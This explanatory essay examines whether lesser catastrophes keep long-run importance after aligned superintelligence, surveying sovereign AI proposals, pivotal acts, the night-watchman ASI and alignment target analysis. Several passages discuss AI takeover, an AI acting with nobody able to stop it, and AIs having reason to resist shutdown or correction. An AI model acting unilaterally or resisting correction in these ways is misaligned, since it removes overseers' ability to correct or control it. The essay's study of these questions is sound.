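# Do lesser catastrophes still matter after a successful transition to aligned superintelligence?

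## What exactly is the question?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. Longtermists, who hold that the effects of present choices on the far future deserve great moral weight, have long debated what would follow its arrival. A common assumption in this debate is that pandemics, wars and collapses that fall short of extinction would lose their long-run importance. On this view, an aligned superintelligence, meaning for now one that does what people want, would prevent every other disaster, while a misaligned one would kill or disempower humanity, after which other disasters would make no difference.

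In December 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill described and rejected this assumption in a draft essay, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum for public comment by colleagues. MacAskill is a cofounder of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. On the view he described, the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across intellectual work) is "nearly binary", either utopia or extinction. He thought this view was too optimistic about how quickly and completely guardian systems, his term for aligned AIs able and permitted to stop catastrophes anywhere, would protect the world. He found it plausible that several rival actors would control superintelligence while coordination between states stayed shaky, and that there would be many opportunities for very large mistakes in the first few decades.

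That reply takes up three short paragraphs of an essay that MacAskill drafted in about a day with heavy help from AI. One reviewer, Oliver Sourbut, in *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*, found the point very clear but complained that MacAskill had stated it "without making much of a case for it", and asked what literature existed. Toby Ord answered, in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, that the assumption had often frustrated him over the past 20 years and that he could remember no good pieces about it. Ord, a philosopher, wrote *The Precipice*, a standard book on existential risk, so his answer is some evidence that few good pieces exist. He guessed that the assumption came partly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who first planned to build a sovereign AI, one that pursues its own long-range goals in the world without needing human approval for each act.

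People who hold the assumption tend not to argue for it at length either. In a passing remark in *All of Sharmake's Comments + Replies*, the forum user Sharmake called advanced AI "very totalizing in its effects" over the medium and long term, and concluded that basically one thing matters.

### Where the transition ends

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. MacAskill has complained that people treat the term as if it meant only extinction, and the phrase "utopia or extinction" encourages this. He expects the human species to survive in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity, and AI to spread to the stars in essentially all of them. The bad side of the supposed binary therefore includes worlds where many people are alive but no longer decide anything important.

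Existential security is a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. The time of perils is the period in which humanity can destroy itself but has not yet reached existential security. It is usually said to have begun with nuclear weapons.

The transition begins with the first AI that can replace human experts and ends once superintelligence exists and has turned out to be either aligned or misaligned. It may not be far off. In the introduction to an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview recorded on 29 June 2026, Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, expects that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Irving thinks the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working once AI exceeds human level.

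The choice of end point for the dangerous period can settle the question by accident, and it nearly did in MacAskill's draft. The draft defined humanity's first run through that period as lasting until "robust existential security", such as stable aligned superintelligence together with reasonably good global governance. Yet most of the essay concerned catastrophes after AGI. A commenter pointed out that robust security requires much more than AGI, and that the arguments for further catastrophes look much weaker once the world has that security. MacAskill agreed and said the run should end when people have solved alignment even for superintelligence, which he expected to happen before good global governance. Another commenter asked why he expected that order, since good governance might come first and give people more time to solve the harder parts of alignment.

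The correction matters because it places the disagreement in the period when superintelligence exists and is aligned but nobody has yet made the world secure. If "successful transition" meant existential security, then by definition no later disaster could add much existential risk, and half of the dispute would disappear. If it meant only that AGI existed, the hardest part of the alignment problem would still lie ahead, and few would deny that a war or a pandemic at that point could ruin the attempt to solve it. Even the corrected definition is a simplification. MacAskill conceded that he was treating alignment as either solved or unsolved, when a catastrophe might strike with the problem half solved.

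### What "aligned" covers

Developers can aim an AI at quite different targets and call each result aligned. The most common target is task preferences, which means the AI does what its users ask, in the way they would like. Companies know how to train for this. They pay people to write good answers and compare the model's attempts, then adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. They have a reason to continue because customers pay for the result. Companies also train their models to refuse many harmful requests, but a model that drafts emails well and refuses to help with poisons still falls far short of promoting human good in general.

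A more ambitious target is human values, the things people actually care about. But people and cultures disagree about these, and some present values are probably mistaken. The most ambitious target is therefore idealised values, which are what people would care about after good reflection. Yudkowsky called this coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. It would be hard to persuade people to accept an AI that corrects their values. Many medieval Europeans would have refused an AI that accepted homosexuality, even if they would have come to accept homosexuality themselves after long reflection.

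An intent-aligned AI does what its operators want; alignment to task preferences is the everyday form of this. A value-aligned AI pursues what people value, or would value after good reflection, whether or not anyone instructs it to. Suppose someone is about to release an engineered virus. A value-aligned superintelligence that learned of the plan would have a reason to stop it even if nobody asked. An intent-aligned one would help to stop it if its operators asked, but if the operators were planning the release themselves, intent alignment alone would not protect anyone from it.

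So the assumption is most plausible when "aligned" means value-aligned and the AI also has the power to act. When people apply it to systems that are aligned only in the weaker sense, it seems more plausible than it should because of its plausibility in the stronger case.

In a February 2025 essay that opens the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a weak but useful definition of solving the problem, based on two goals. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do. People solve the alignment problem if they achieve both goals while building superintelligent AI agents and becoming able to draw safely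 on those agents' main beneficial abilities. Carlsmith uses other terms for other ways of not failing. People avoid the problem if they never build such agents, and they handle it if they build them but can use them safely only for, say, mathematics research.

Carlsmith acknowledges that his definition leaves a great deal open. The safety condition covers only loss of control to AI. If a dictator puts an AI general in charge of his army and it invades a neighbouring country as he intended, the AI has not gone rogue. The benefits condition requires access but not good use, so a totalitarian regime that used its superintelligence mainly for bad ends could still satisfy it. A world can therefore solve alignment in Carlsmith's sense while a war of conquest is under way.

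Meeting this definition also does not guarantee that safety will last. Carlsmith distinguishes his standard from "permanent safety", in which loss of control never happens, and from "near-term safety", in which it does not happen in roughly the first few decades after superintelligence. For example, a developer might solve the problem when a rogue AI is already loose, or while holding too small a share of the world's power to restrain reckless competitors. He also does not require "complete alignment", in which AIs fully share the values people would endorse in the limit of reflection. That is close to the idealised target, and he doubts that anyone needs it to get the main benefits.

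None of this means that Carlsmith opposes the view MacAskill rejects. He chose a weak definition partly to focus on the technical problem, and he values a solution mainly because it would give people safe, superintelligent help with the problems that remain, including the next generation of AI, coordination between rivals, and other pressing existential risks. That help might be enough, but people would have to ask for it and act on it in time, and alignment doesn't guarantee that they will.

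### Three claims in one

The assumption combines three separate claims about the world after alignment. The outcome claim is that the transition ends either in near-complete safety from existential catastrophe or in ruin, with little in between. The speed claim is that safety follows soon after alignment. The coverage claim is that this safety extends to every danger, including disasters that would never have threatened humanity's survival.

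Any of these claims can fail while the others hold. For example, several rival states might each have an aligned superintelligence that quickly makes that state's territory safe from disease and attack but is not allowed to act abroad. Protection would be fast and broad wherever it existed, but the outcome claim would fail because the world as a whole would be stuck between safety and ruin.

The world might become fully secure only after 20 years of building the defences and agreeing on who runs them. In that case, only the claim about speed would be false. If the yearly chance of a civilisation-wrecking disaster during those years were one in 200 (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one over the 20 years would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5 per cent.

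A hypothetical guardian system illustrates the coverage claim. It comes into force within months and blocks anything that might end humanity, but its operators have not authorised it to interfere in smaller wars or in how governments treat their own people. A famine that kills 100 million people could still happen.

MacAskill's objection to the "speed and completeness" of the transition covers all three claims, because an incomplete transition might protect only part of the world or leave out some dangers. He needs only one of the claims to be false, while a defender of the assumption needs all three to be true. This favours the sceptic less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the claims are probably correlated to some degree. A single guardian system with worldwide authority and good values would make all three true, and a successful sovereign AI would have been roughly that. Second,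 a claim can be false by a small margin. If safety took six months to arrive instead of six days, the speed claim would be false, but without much consequence.

### Which catastrophes, and relevant to what

A lesser catastrophe is a large-scale disaster or lasting harm that is not an existential catastrophe. This category is broad and can mislead, because its members could affect the far future in quite different ways.

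Some lesser catastrophes kill enormous numbers of people but leave civilisation's technology and institutions intact or repairable within a few decades. The deaths would be terrible, but the world a thousand years later might not be much different.

Other catastrophes would take the technology away. MacAskill calls a catastrophe a catastrophic setback if it returns civilisation to the technological level of at least 100 years earlier. Even if 99.9 per cent of people died, leaving eight million, he would put the chance of eventually regaining today's technology at well over 95 per cent. But if the aligned AI were lost too, the survivors' descendants would have to build superintelligence again and face the alignment problem again. MacAskill calls the extra danger from this repetition Sisyphus risk. He also sketches a slower route that doesn't require mass death, in which a political backlash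 leads to a ban on advanced AI, birth rates keep falling, and complex industry breaks down over centuries.

Commenters on the draft doubted that a century was the right measure. A collapse more than 100 years after people had built aligned superintelligence might set the world back by a century without returning it to a time before the alignment problem was solved. But a ten-year setback soon after the breakthrough could make people repeat much of the dangerous period. The commenters' criticism implies that the test should be whether civilisation falls back to a point before it had working aligned superintelligence, however many years of progress it loses. The criticism looks right, although MacAskill's definition is easy to apply.

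The remaining kind is lasting harm without collapse. Technology survives and there may be no mass deaths, but for a very long time the world has worse institutions or values than it might have had, as when a lasting tyranny rules part of the world. This kind is hard to separate cleanly from existential catastrophe, since a harm that is permanent and drastic enough for humanity as a whole would count as existential.

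"Relevant" also has two senses. A catastrophe can matter because it is dreadful for those who suffer it, and nobody in this debate disputes that a war killing a billion people would be dreadful whether or not an aligned superintelligence existed. It can also matter because it changes the long-run future, which is where people disagree. Confusing the two senses has led to bitter arguments. The philosopher Émile Torres attacked longtermism in a short book whose title asks whether the great tragedies of history were "mere ripples", a phrase that Nick Bostrom, a founder of the study of existential risk, had used for past disasters compared with the whole human story. *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism* concedes that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are valid, but argues that newer statements of the position, most prominently Ord's, do not face the same challenges. Accepting or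 rejecting that verdict does not settle whether a given disaster would alter the far future.

A lesser catastrophe could affect the long-term future in two ways. It might raise the probability of a later existential catastrophe, as a collapse would if it forced people to build superintelligence a second time. Or it might leave that probability unchanged but make the future worse even if no existential catastrophe occurs. MacAskill calls these the existential impact and the trajectory impact of an event. He suspects that for catastrophic setbacks the trajectory impact may be at least as large as the existential impact, though he is unsure whether it would be good or bad.

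Whether an issue matters in the long run is also a separate question from whether it deserves attention now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that people cannot always leave the challenges of advanced AI other than alignment to future AI systems. A critic objected that the paper assumed superintelligence can be aligned or controlled, and said the other challenges become relevant only once someone can do that. In a March 2025 discussion of the paper, Moorhouse agreed that failure at alignment undermines nearly every other issue, but denied that alignment is therefore the only thing worth working on, because priorities also depend on how likely failure is and how much anyone can do about it. Someone who thinks AI takeover is overwhelmingly likely can reasonably work only on preventing it and still believe that a war ten years after a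 successful transition would change the course of history.

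## How were early sovereign AI proposals meant to remove other dangers?

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small group that hoped to build the first superintelligence and make it benevolent. If the group succeeded, somebody would have to decide what the machine should do, and Yudkowsky (2004) explained what he would choose in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. His design is the best-known early plan for a sovereign AI. Ord partly traced the all-or-nothing assumption to plans of this kind.

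### What the AI would work out

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing a decision from a volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He wrongly guesses box A and asks for it. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what that person would choose under better conditions.

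The AI would model what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had matured further together. It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agreed, hence "coherent" in the name. The strength and clarity of wishes would count as well as the number of people who held them, so a strong and settled wish among 10 per cent of people might counter a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also proposed that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing something about, which would make stopping a plague one of the easiest acts to justify. Within two days of drafting the essay, however, he had reclassified this rule as a guess about what a pleasant future would look like, and he thought programmers should be wary of building in such guesses from the start.

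Yudkowsky wanted the programmers to build in an "initial dynamic", the procedure with which the AI begins. It would extrapolate people's wishes to find out what code they would want the AI to run, and that code could replace the procedure. The result might be a different AI, a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. The programmers therefore wouldn't need to get everything right, provided that their first version could find and correct their mistakes. As safeguards, the AI would stop if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, and a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. But Yudkowsky expected that someone would eventually make a last decision and set the AI irrevocably in motion, after which the programmers would have no special role.

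Yudkowsky wrote little about dangerous technologies other than AI, and did not explain how his proposed AI would deal with pathogens or nuclear weapons. His essay focuses on the threat of a rival AI. He feared that someone careless would build a self-improving system first, and that cheaper computing made this easier every year. He only hinted at other dangers. A reader, Samantha Atkins, described the plan as removing humanity's ability "to do itself in" and asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead. Yudkowsky did not dispute the description, and replied that he wanted to give people a breathing space in which to grow up. Elsewhere he wrote of "emergency first aid" for civilisation.

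In a later paper from the same institute, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) were more explicit, but only in one sentence. They wrote that an AI smarter than humans could help to eradicate diseases and "avert long-term nuclear risks". They were responding to calls to restrict dangerous technologies, and gave these benefits as a reason to build safe AI. They did not explain how the AI would avert a nuclear war.

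### Bostrom's sovereign, and which technology should come first

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) introduced the term "sovereign" for an AI that acts without needing commands, and distinguished it from three other kinds of system. An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a tool is software, such as a route planner, that does a job without having goals of its own.

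Faced with an engineered virus, scientists could ask an oracle how to make a vaccine, order a genie to manufacture it, or use a tool to predict the shape of the virus's proteins. In each case somebody first has to notice the virus and decide to act, whereas a sovereign with the right goals could stop it without being asked.

Bostrom also uses the term singleton, which means a world order with a single decision-maker at the top level. The decision-maker could be an AI, a world government, or a group of states bound together by treaty. A world government that used only genies would therefore be a singleton, but a sovereign AI with strong rivals would not form one. The online reading group notes *Superintelligence 8* summarise Bostrom's idea of a "wise singleton", which is patient and careful about existential risks, coordinates internally and has no opponents. Bostrom thought that such a singleton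 could take over much of the accessible universe with no more than present human intelligence. If so, a good part of the safety in this picture comes from prudence and the absence of opponents, and superintelligence matters mainly as a way to get them.

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, he also argued that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before other dangerous inventions such as advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines from individual molecules. He reasoned that a superintelligence could take measures against most natural hazards and would reduce many of the risks that people create. It would make fewer mistakes than humans, notice more often when precautions were needed, and carry them out competently.

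Suppose, for illustration, that the arrival of superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and that engineered pathogens and nanotechnology carry 5 per cent each if people face them unaided. If superintelligence comes last, humanity has to survive all three, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 19 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other two risks, the total is 10 per cent. If it only halves them, the total is about 14 per cent, so even partial protection favours developing superintelligence first. This holds only if the risk from superintelligence itself stays roughly constant. If hurrying doubled that risk to 20 per cent, it would be safer to develop superintelligence last, even if developing it first would remove the other two risks completely.

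Bostrom also wrote that superintelligence might only demote some natural hazards to the "non-existential category", for instance by helping people to settle space. An asteroid that struck Earth after people had settled elsewhere might kill billions without ending humanity's prospects. His argument was about existential risk, so it allows for lesser catastrophes like this one.

### From one program to a safe world

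Together these writings suggest how a single AI could make the whole world safe. Developers first build an AI that is good at AI research. The AI improves its own code, and each improved version finds further improvements. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected this to go quickly, partly because there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies. The AI's goals must stay the same through perhaps a million changes. They argued that an AI would protect most goals it might have, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. The argument is reasonable, but it applies only if the AI can predict what each change will do to it, and it would protect a bad goal too.

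The AI then pulls so far ahead that nobody can compete with it. This requires a single system, or several that act as one. It also depends on how quickly the AI improves itself relative to its lead over rivals. A project's six-week lead helps little if self-improvement takes several years.

Once a sovereign AI is ahead of other AI projects, it acts without further approval, so it needs the right goals from the start. To stop someone from making a dangerous pathogen, it must detect the work in any laboratory on Earth and intervene in time. It must also be able to detect and stop missiles, as well as a rival AI project in a country whose government doesn't want its help. It therefore needs global reach for as long as these dangers exist.

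If all these conditions hold, the all-or-nothing assumption follows. A single, stable AI with global reach and the right target would prevent whatever threatened the future and would go on doing so. With the wrong target, it would use the same powers to stop anyone from correcting it. In that case, Bostrom wrote in his preface, "our fate would be sealed". The target decides which outcome people get, but both outcomes are so extreme because one system has permanent control of the whole world.

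The argument still has a gap, because a target can be nearly right. Yudkowsky mentioned *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story where robots protect people from pain and danger without regard for their liberty. He counted that world as one where humankind's future is lost. Someone who thought it was much worse than it could have been, but not lost, would place it between safety and ruin, even though a single machine controlled everything.

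### The retreat from the sovereign

MIRI later dropped the plan to build a sovereign first. By 2017 it described an "acute risk period", in which somebody could destroy the world soon after learning how to build AGI, followed by a stable period in which people could take their time over the long-run future. To end the acute period, people would need only a limited AI that could safely do one very hard task. The usual example was putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate. This task would take superhuman engineering but much less knowledge of human values than a sovereign would need.

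The task that mattered became known as a pivotal act. Yudkowsky explained the idea in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so. He argued that someone therefore had to use an early AGI to stop the rest. He gave the example of burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to show roughly how powerful the act would have to be, though he said he wouldn't actually recommend it. He thought no weaker, safer use of AI would be enough.

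Point 24 of the essay compares the two targets. A sovereign in the style of coherent extrapolated volition would want exactly what people would want on reflection, so they could safely run it with no way to stop it. A corrigible AGI would not fully share people's wants but would let them correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky thought both were out of reach with existing methods, and the sovereign more so. He believed human values were too complicated to teach an AI on the first attempt, and that a failed first attempt would kill everyone. Corrigibility was hard because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being shut down, and MIRI's researchers had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would accept a shutdown without trying to cause one.

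These arguments and a report of one group's failure can't establish how hard either target is. The comparison between the two is more believable than the claim that both are hopeless, because building an AI that has to be right about everything people value, with nobody able to correct it, requires more than building one that has to do a single job and then stop.

The retreat weakens the case for the assumption. A pivotal act such as destroying chips removes rival AIs, but it does nothing about a virus or a nuclear arsenal unless the operators also use their AI against those threats. Someone must also enforce the ban on chips, perhaps for decades, while others look for ways to compute without them. Whoever did this would become a kind of world government, and could make mistakes or abuse its power as any government can.

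Yudkowsky's standard of success had also become so low that success could include the deadliest disaster in history. He wrote that he would accept a useful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". His point was that even this was far off, and he added that anyone who got that far could probably bring the risk below 5 per cent with slightly more effort.

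### The night watchman

A more recent proposal keeps the worldwide guardian but gives it much less to do. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, alignment researcher Eric Neyman (2025) asked what people should do with superintelligence (ASI) if they managed to align it. He developed the idea during a week's visit to Forethought, which did not endorse it. The name comes from political theory, where a night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and does little else.

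Neyman's AI would keep the peace between countries and prevent catastrophes such as genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary crime to national governments. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy the invading force's weapons without injuring anyone. It would block or inspect rival superintelligences, and keep improving itself so that it could safely permit more powerful AI elsewhere. It would also stop states from claiming distant parts of space too early or using AI to make authoritarian rule permanent. The major powers would agree on its duties in advance, perhaps in a treaty between the United States and China, and could amend them or retire the AI by consensus.

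This kind of AI is still a sovereign in a narrow sense, since nobody approves each of its actions. It also needs global reach, stable goals and a large lead over other AIs. But its makers would not have to teach it everything people value, because it would leave the larger questions about the future to them. It might therefore be easier to achieve than coherent extrapolated volition, but it would still be difficult, because the AI would have to tell an invasion from a military exercise, and a bioweapon from vaccine research, while people tried to deceive it.

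Neyman proposed it because he expects the arrival of superintelligence to be chaotic and frightening even if people fully solve the alignment problem. Small groups might use widely available AI to make bioweapons, or a state falling behind might start a nuclear war to stop its enemy from gaining a decisive lead. He thinks people will still have to negotiate and build safety after they know how to align AI.

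The compromises that might make the plan acceptable would also leave some dangers in place. Neyman suggests that China might join only if the treaty exempted military action against Taiwan, an exception he would regret. The watchman would then not stop a war that could kill a great many people. If the powers could not trust one shared system, he suggests an American watchman and a Chinese one, each overseeing the other side, but he leaves open what would happen when they disagreed. A commenter added that superintelligent propaganda could do great damage without violence, and that the watchman would struggle to distinguish it from legitimate persuasion. People might also slowly lose influence as AIs took over the economy, even if peace held.

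### Politics before the transition, and bad targets after it

Yudkowsky's early plan assumed that a careful group would get there first. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this unrealistic. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he argued that the Singularity Institute would be competing with Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense, and that even if it won, the US government would take over the project. As a precedent he cited George Davida, a Milwaukee professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, was threatened with prison if he continued or publicised his work. Hibbard was right about the competition, since large companies now build the most powerful AI and the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, never built a superintelligence. Whether a government would seize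 such a project is still conjecture.

As a safeguard, Yudkowsky's AI would shut itself down if people's extrapolated wishes did not agree. Hibbard also asked what would then prevent others from building superintelligence by other methods. The essay contains no good answer. A shutdown would avoid one kind of mistake but leave the world with no guardian against the same rivals. Hibbard's complaint that the plan fixed a final state for humanity was weaker, because Yudkowsky had allowed the first procedure to replace itself and did not expect people to use it for ever.

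Thomas Cederborg worries about what a proposed sovereign AI would do if developers built it exactly as they intended, and he calls the study of this question alignment target analysis. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg, 2025) starts with an AI that always picks the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. If 51 per cent of people agreed on everything and mildly preferred that the other 49 per cent suffer as much as possible, the AI would have to make them suffer. In ordinary politics the danger of civil war would deter such a majority, but an all-powerful AI could persecute the minority without risk or sacrifice for the majority.

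In another of his examples, a technical choice lets one person outweigh everyone else. The AI gives each person a utility function, a set of numbers for how much that person values each option. It rescales these functions to have the same variance, a measure of spread, and picks the option with the highest total. One person, Bob, values a single option at 1 and every other option at 0. With N options, the variance of his numbers is about 1/N, so rescaling it to 1 puts his favourite about √N units above the rest. With 10²⁴ options, that gap is a trillion units. If an ordinary person's best and worst options differ by about four units after rescaling, the differences for eight billion people add up to only about 32 billion. Bob would get his way even if everyone else ranked his favourite last.

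Cederborg's most important case is a later version of Yudkowsky's proposal. In Parliamentarian CEV, each person has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate knowing that a lottery will settle the vote if they fail to agree. The lottery gives minorities some bargaining power, but it also helps Bill, who thinks everyone else deserves to suffer. The other delegates will make concessions to remove even a tiny chance that he wins, and the worse the harm he wants, the more they will concede. In 2023, Yudkowsky added a description of this problem to his page on the proposal.

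In an earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggested giving each person real influence over which preferences about that person the AI adopts. One reader of the same post agreed that the problem would arise even with five people, if one were a sadist, but doubted that a real superintelligence would have goals as clean as those in the example. That is a fair doubt about the forecast, but it doesn't defend the design, because developers who did give an AI such clean goals would get the bad result. Cederborg and Chi wrote in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that no research project was dedicated to such questions, so these results come from a few forum posts and their readers.

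In each of Cederborg's examples, the developers succeed in giving the sovereign the target they intended, so the examples show that alignment does not guarantee safety. A sovereign with a terrible target could produce a result worse than extinction. The examples do not make intermediate outcomes more likely, though, because such a sovereign would be just as permanent as one with a good target.

### Would a perfect sovereign prevent every lesser harm?

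Yudkowsky did not want the AI to manage the details of anyone's life, and it probably would not have. He hoped it would set a few background rules for the world, much as nature does now. It would look for a good enough solution and leave people to decide the rest of their future. He had once wanted to rule out even the smallest effect on a person without that person's consent, but he gave this up because so much of human life consists of such effects.

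Respect for freedom seems a poor reason to allow a war that killed 100 million people, most of whom never agreed to it. The AI could disable the weapons, as Neyman's watchman would, and leave both countries to govern themselves. Respect for freedom also seems a poor reason to allow a pandemic if the AI could destroy the virus without confining anyone. Extrapolated humanity would very likely want prevention that restricts freedom so little, so a perfect sovereign would remove most disasters that involve mass death.

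Freedom matters more when the harm comes from how people choose to live or what they believe. A community might raise its children under harsh and ignorant customs, or people across a whole culture might persuade one another of beliefs that lead to centuries of stagnation. The AI could prevent this only by controlling upbringing or persuasion, and people might reasonably prefer the harm to that control.

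Yudkowsky himself raised a worse case. If most people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, because the majority would lose nothing by it. An AI that permitted this would be working as designed. Yudkowsky called this outcome a real possibility, but he thought that programmers who tried to rule it out in advance would be taking over the world.

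### How far Ord's guess holds up

Ord's guess is plausible, though the only evidence is his memory of the period and the resemblance between the texts. The assumption MacAskill described and the sovereign plans both involve a single turning point, after which one power protects or ruins the whole world for good. Bostrom wrote in his preface that "whether we succeed or fail", superintelligence is probably the last challenge humanity will face. People could easily have remembered that conclusion and forgotten the assumptions that supported it, which were a single AI, global reach and a carefully chosen target. The inference from "aligned" to "safe everywhere, and soon" looks inherited from these plans.

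The view that lesser catastrophes matter little has an older source, which does not depend on AI. Bostrom made his "mere ripples" remark in *Existential Risks* (2002), two years before Yudkowsky's proposal, alongside the observation that no past disaster had determined the long-term fate of the species. Anyone persuaded by this would already have expected civilisation to recover from a war or a plague. But Bostrom's remark was about past disasters, which happened when there was no aligned superintelligence to lose.

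The expectation of lasting safety also comes from an argument that does not require a single AI to take charge. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page on the *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, has argued that existential risk will probably fall close to zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. One of his reasons is that wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. This would be slow, and a collapse could interrupt it, so his argument supports confidence in eventual safety but not in safety soon after alignment.

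The other half of the assumption, that later disasters would not matter if a misaligned AI killed everyone, doesn't depend on the sovereign plans.

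## Why might the outcome be all or nothing?

Some people who never planned to build a sovereign AI also expect superintelligence to leave little room between triumph and ruin. Their reasons are scattered over a short paper, an essay and some forum threads. Put together as strongly as possible, their case has four premises:

1. A superintelligence will have enough power to decide the whole future, and power on that scale pushes outcomes to extremes.
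2. An AI that cares about people just enough to keep them alive, and no more, is very unlikely.
3. A world in which many groups could build a dangerous superintelligence cannot last. Before long, either somebody takes control or somebody destroys everything.
4. If people direct a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, the future will be nearly as good as it could possibly be.

If all four premises are true, the future will soon become either superb or almost worthless. The conclusion follows well enough from the premises, but each premise is weaker than it looks.

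### Does great power lead to extreme outcomes?

Worley (2019) stated the first premise most plainly, in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*. He expected superintelligent AI to bring either existential catastrophe or massive benefits, with "little room for mildly bad, mildly good, or neutral outcomes". He therefore argued that researchers should prefer mistakenly rejecting an alignment method that would have worked, which delays the benefits, to trusting one that fails, which may lose everything. For the same reason, he thought they should rest their methods on as few doubtful assumptions as possible.

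Worley cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the two-peaked pattern rather than arguing for it himself. His advice to be cautious doesn't depend on the pattern, because caution makes sense whenever failure is much worse than delay, however many middling outcomes there are.

A more powerful agent can bring about more outcomes, but what it does depends on its aims and on who opposes it. Neyman's night watchman could disarm any army on Earth, and would use that ability to let ordinary politics continue. Opposed powers can also cancel out. If superhuman prosecutors faced superhuman defence lawyers, the verdicts might be much the same as now. So the premise holds only for an AI that has no serious opponents and wants to remake the world.

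### Must an AI pursue one goal without limit?

The example of the lawyers comes from *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published in August 2022. The paper gives a long list of gaps in the usual case for AI catastrophe. For many of the gaps, it sketches the world that might result, and most of these worlds are middling. Grace allowed that somebody might be able to fill any given gap.

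Much of the usual case assumes that an advanced AI will be a utility maximiser, which always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of how good the world is. Most such measures give it a reason to want everything. In Grace's example, one agent wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. A universe of red cubes could satisfy both, but they will probably fight over energy if there isn't enough for both projects.

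No physical system can maximise perfectly, because the calculations are too hard. Real systems lie somewhere between a thermostat and a machine that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace doubts that customers want systems close to the second, because a maximiser that does terrible damage whenever its owner states a goal slightly wrongly is a bad product. She imagines AIs that try to make Walmart profitable, win elections for the Democrats or direct traffic. They plan and forecast well, but they don't invent technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because they never learned to behave that way.

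One reply is that an AI with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent, and would become more like a maximiser as it did so. Grace answers with the example of an AI that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular. She concedes that changes like this are probably rarer than ones that help, so her example shows only that fixing inconsistencies might not turn the AI fully into a maximiser.

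An AI might also care only about the near future. If it mainly wants to win a timed game of chess, it would be foolish to spend that time acquiring resources. People seldom plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train AI to do so.

One of Grace's sketches, in which customers mostly want systems like the image generator DALL-E, has dated. DALL-E turns a request into a picture without trying to achieve anything in the world, but companies now sell AI that works through long tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. Grace's main point still stands, because an AI can finish a long task without wanting to control the universe.

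Her arguments about power are weaker when applied to superintelligence, because she had in mind AI only somewhat more capable than the best humans. She points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. This is a good reason to doubt that a single slightly superhuman AI could outdo a whole society, but it gives little reason to doubt that a superintelligence running as millions of copies could.

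### The narrow target

The second premise, the narrow-target argument, appears in a forum discussion about whether humanity should ever build AGI. One participant worried that a half-aligned AI might cause suffering on an enormous scale. Another was not very worried, because that outcome would require developers to make just enough progress for the AI to care about humans being around, without solving the whole problem. The commenter wrote that this "feels like a narrow space" but did not elaborate.

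Grace's reconstruction of the usual case gives better reasons. Most goals would give a powerful AI an incentive to control everything, including whatever people need to live. Human value may also be "fragile", meaning that an AI with almost the right values would still create a nearly worthless future. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that had learned everything people care about except their dislike of boredom, and so might repeat one perfect moment for ever.

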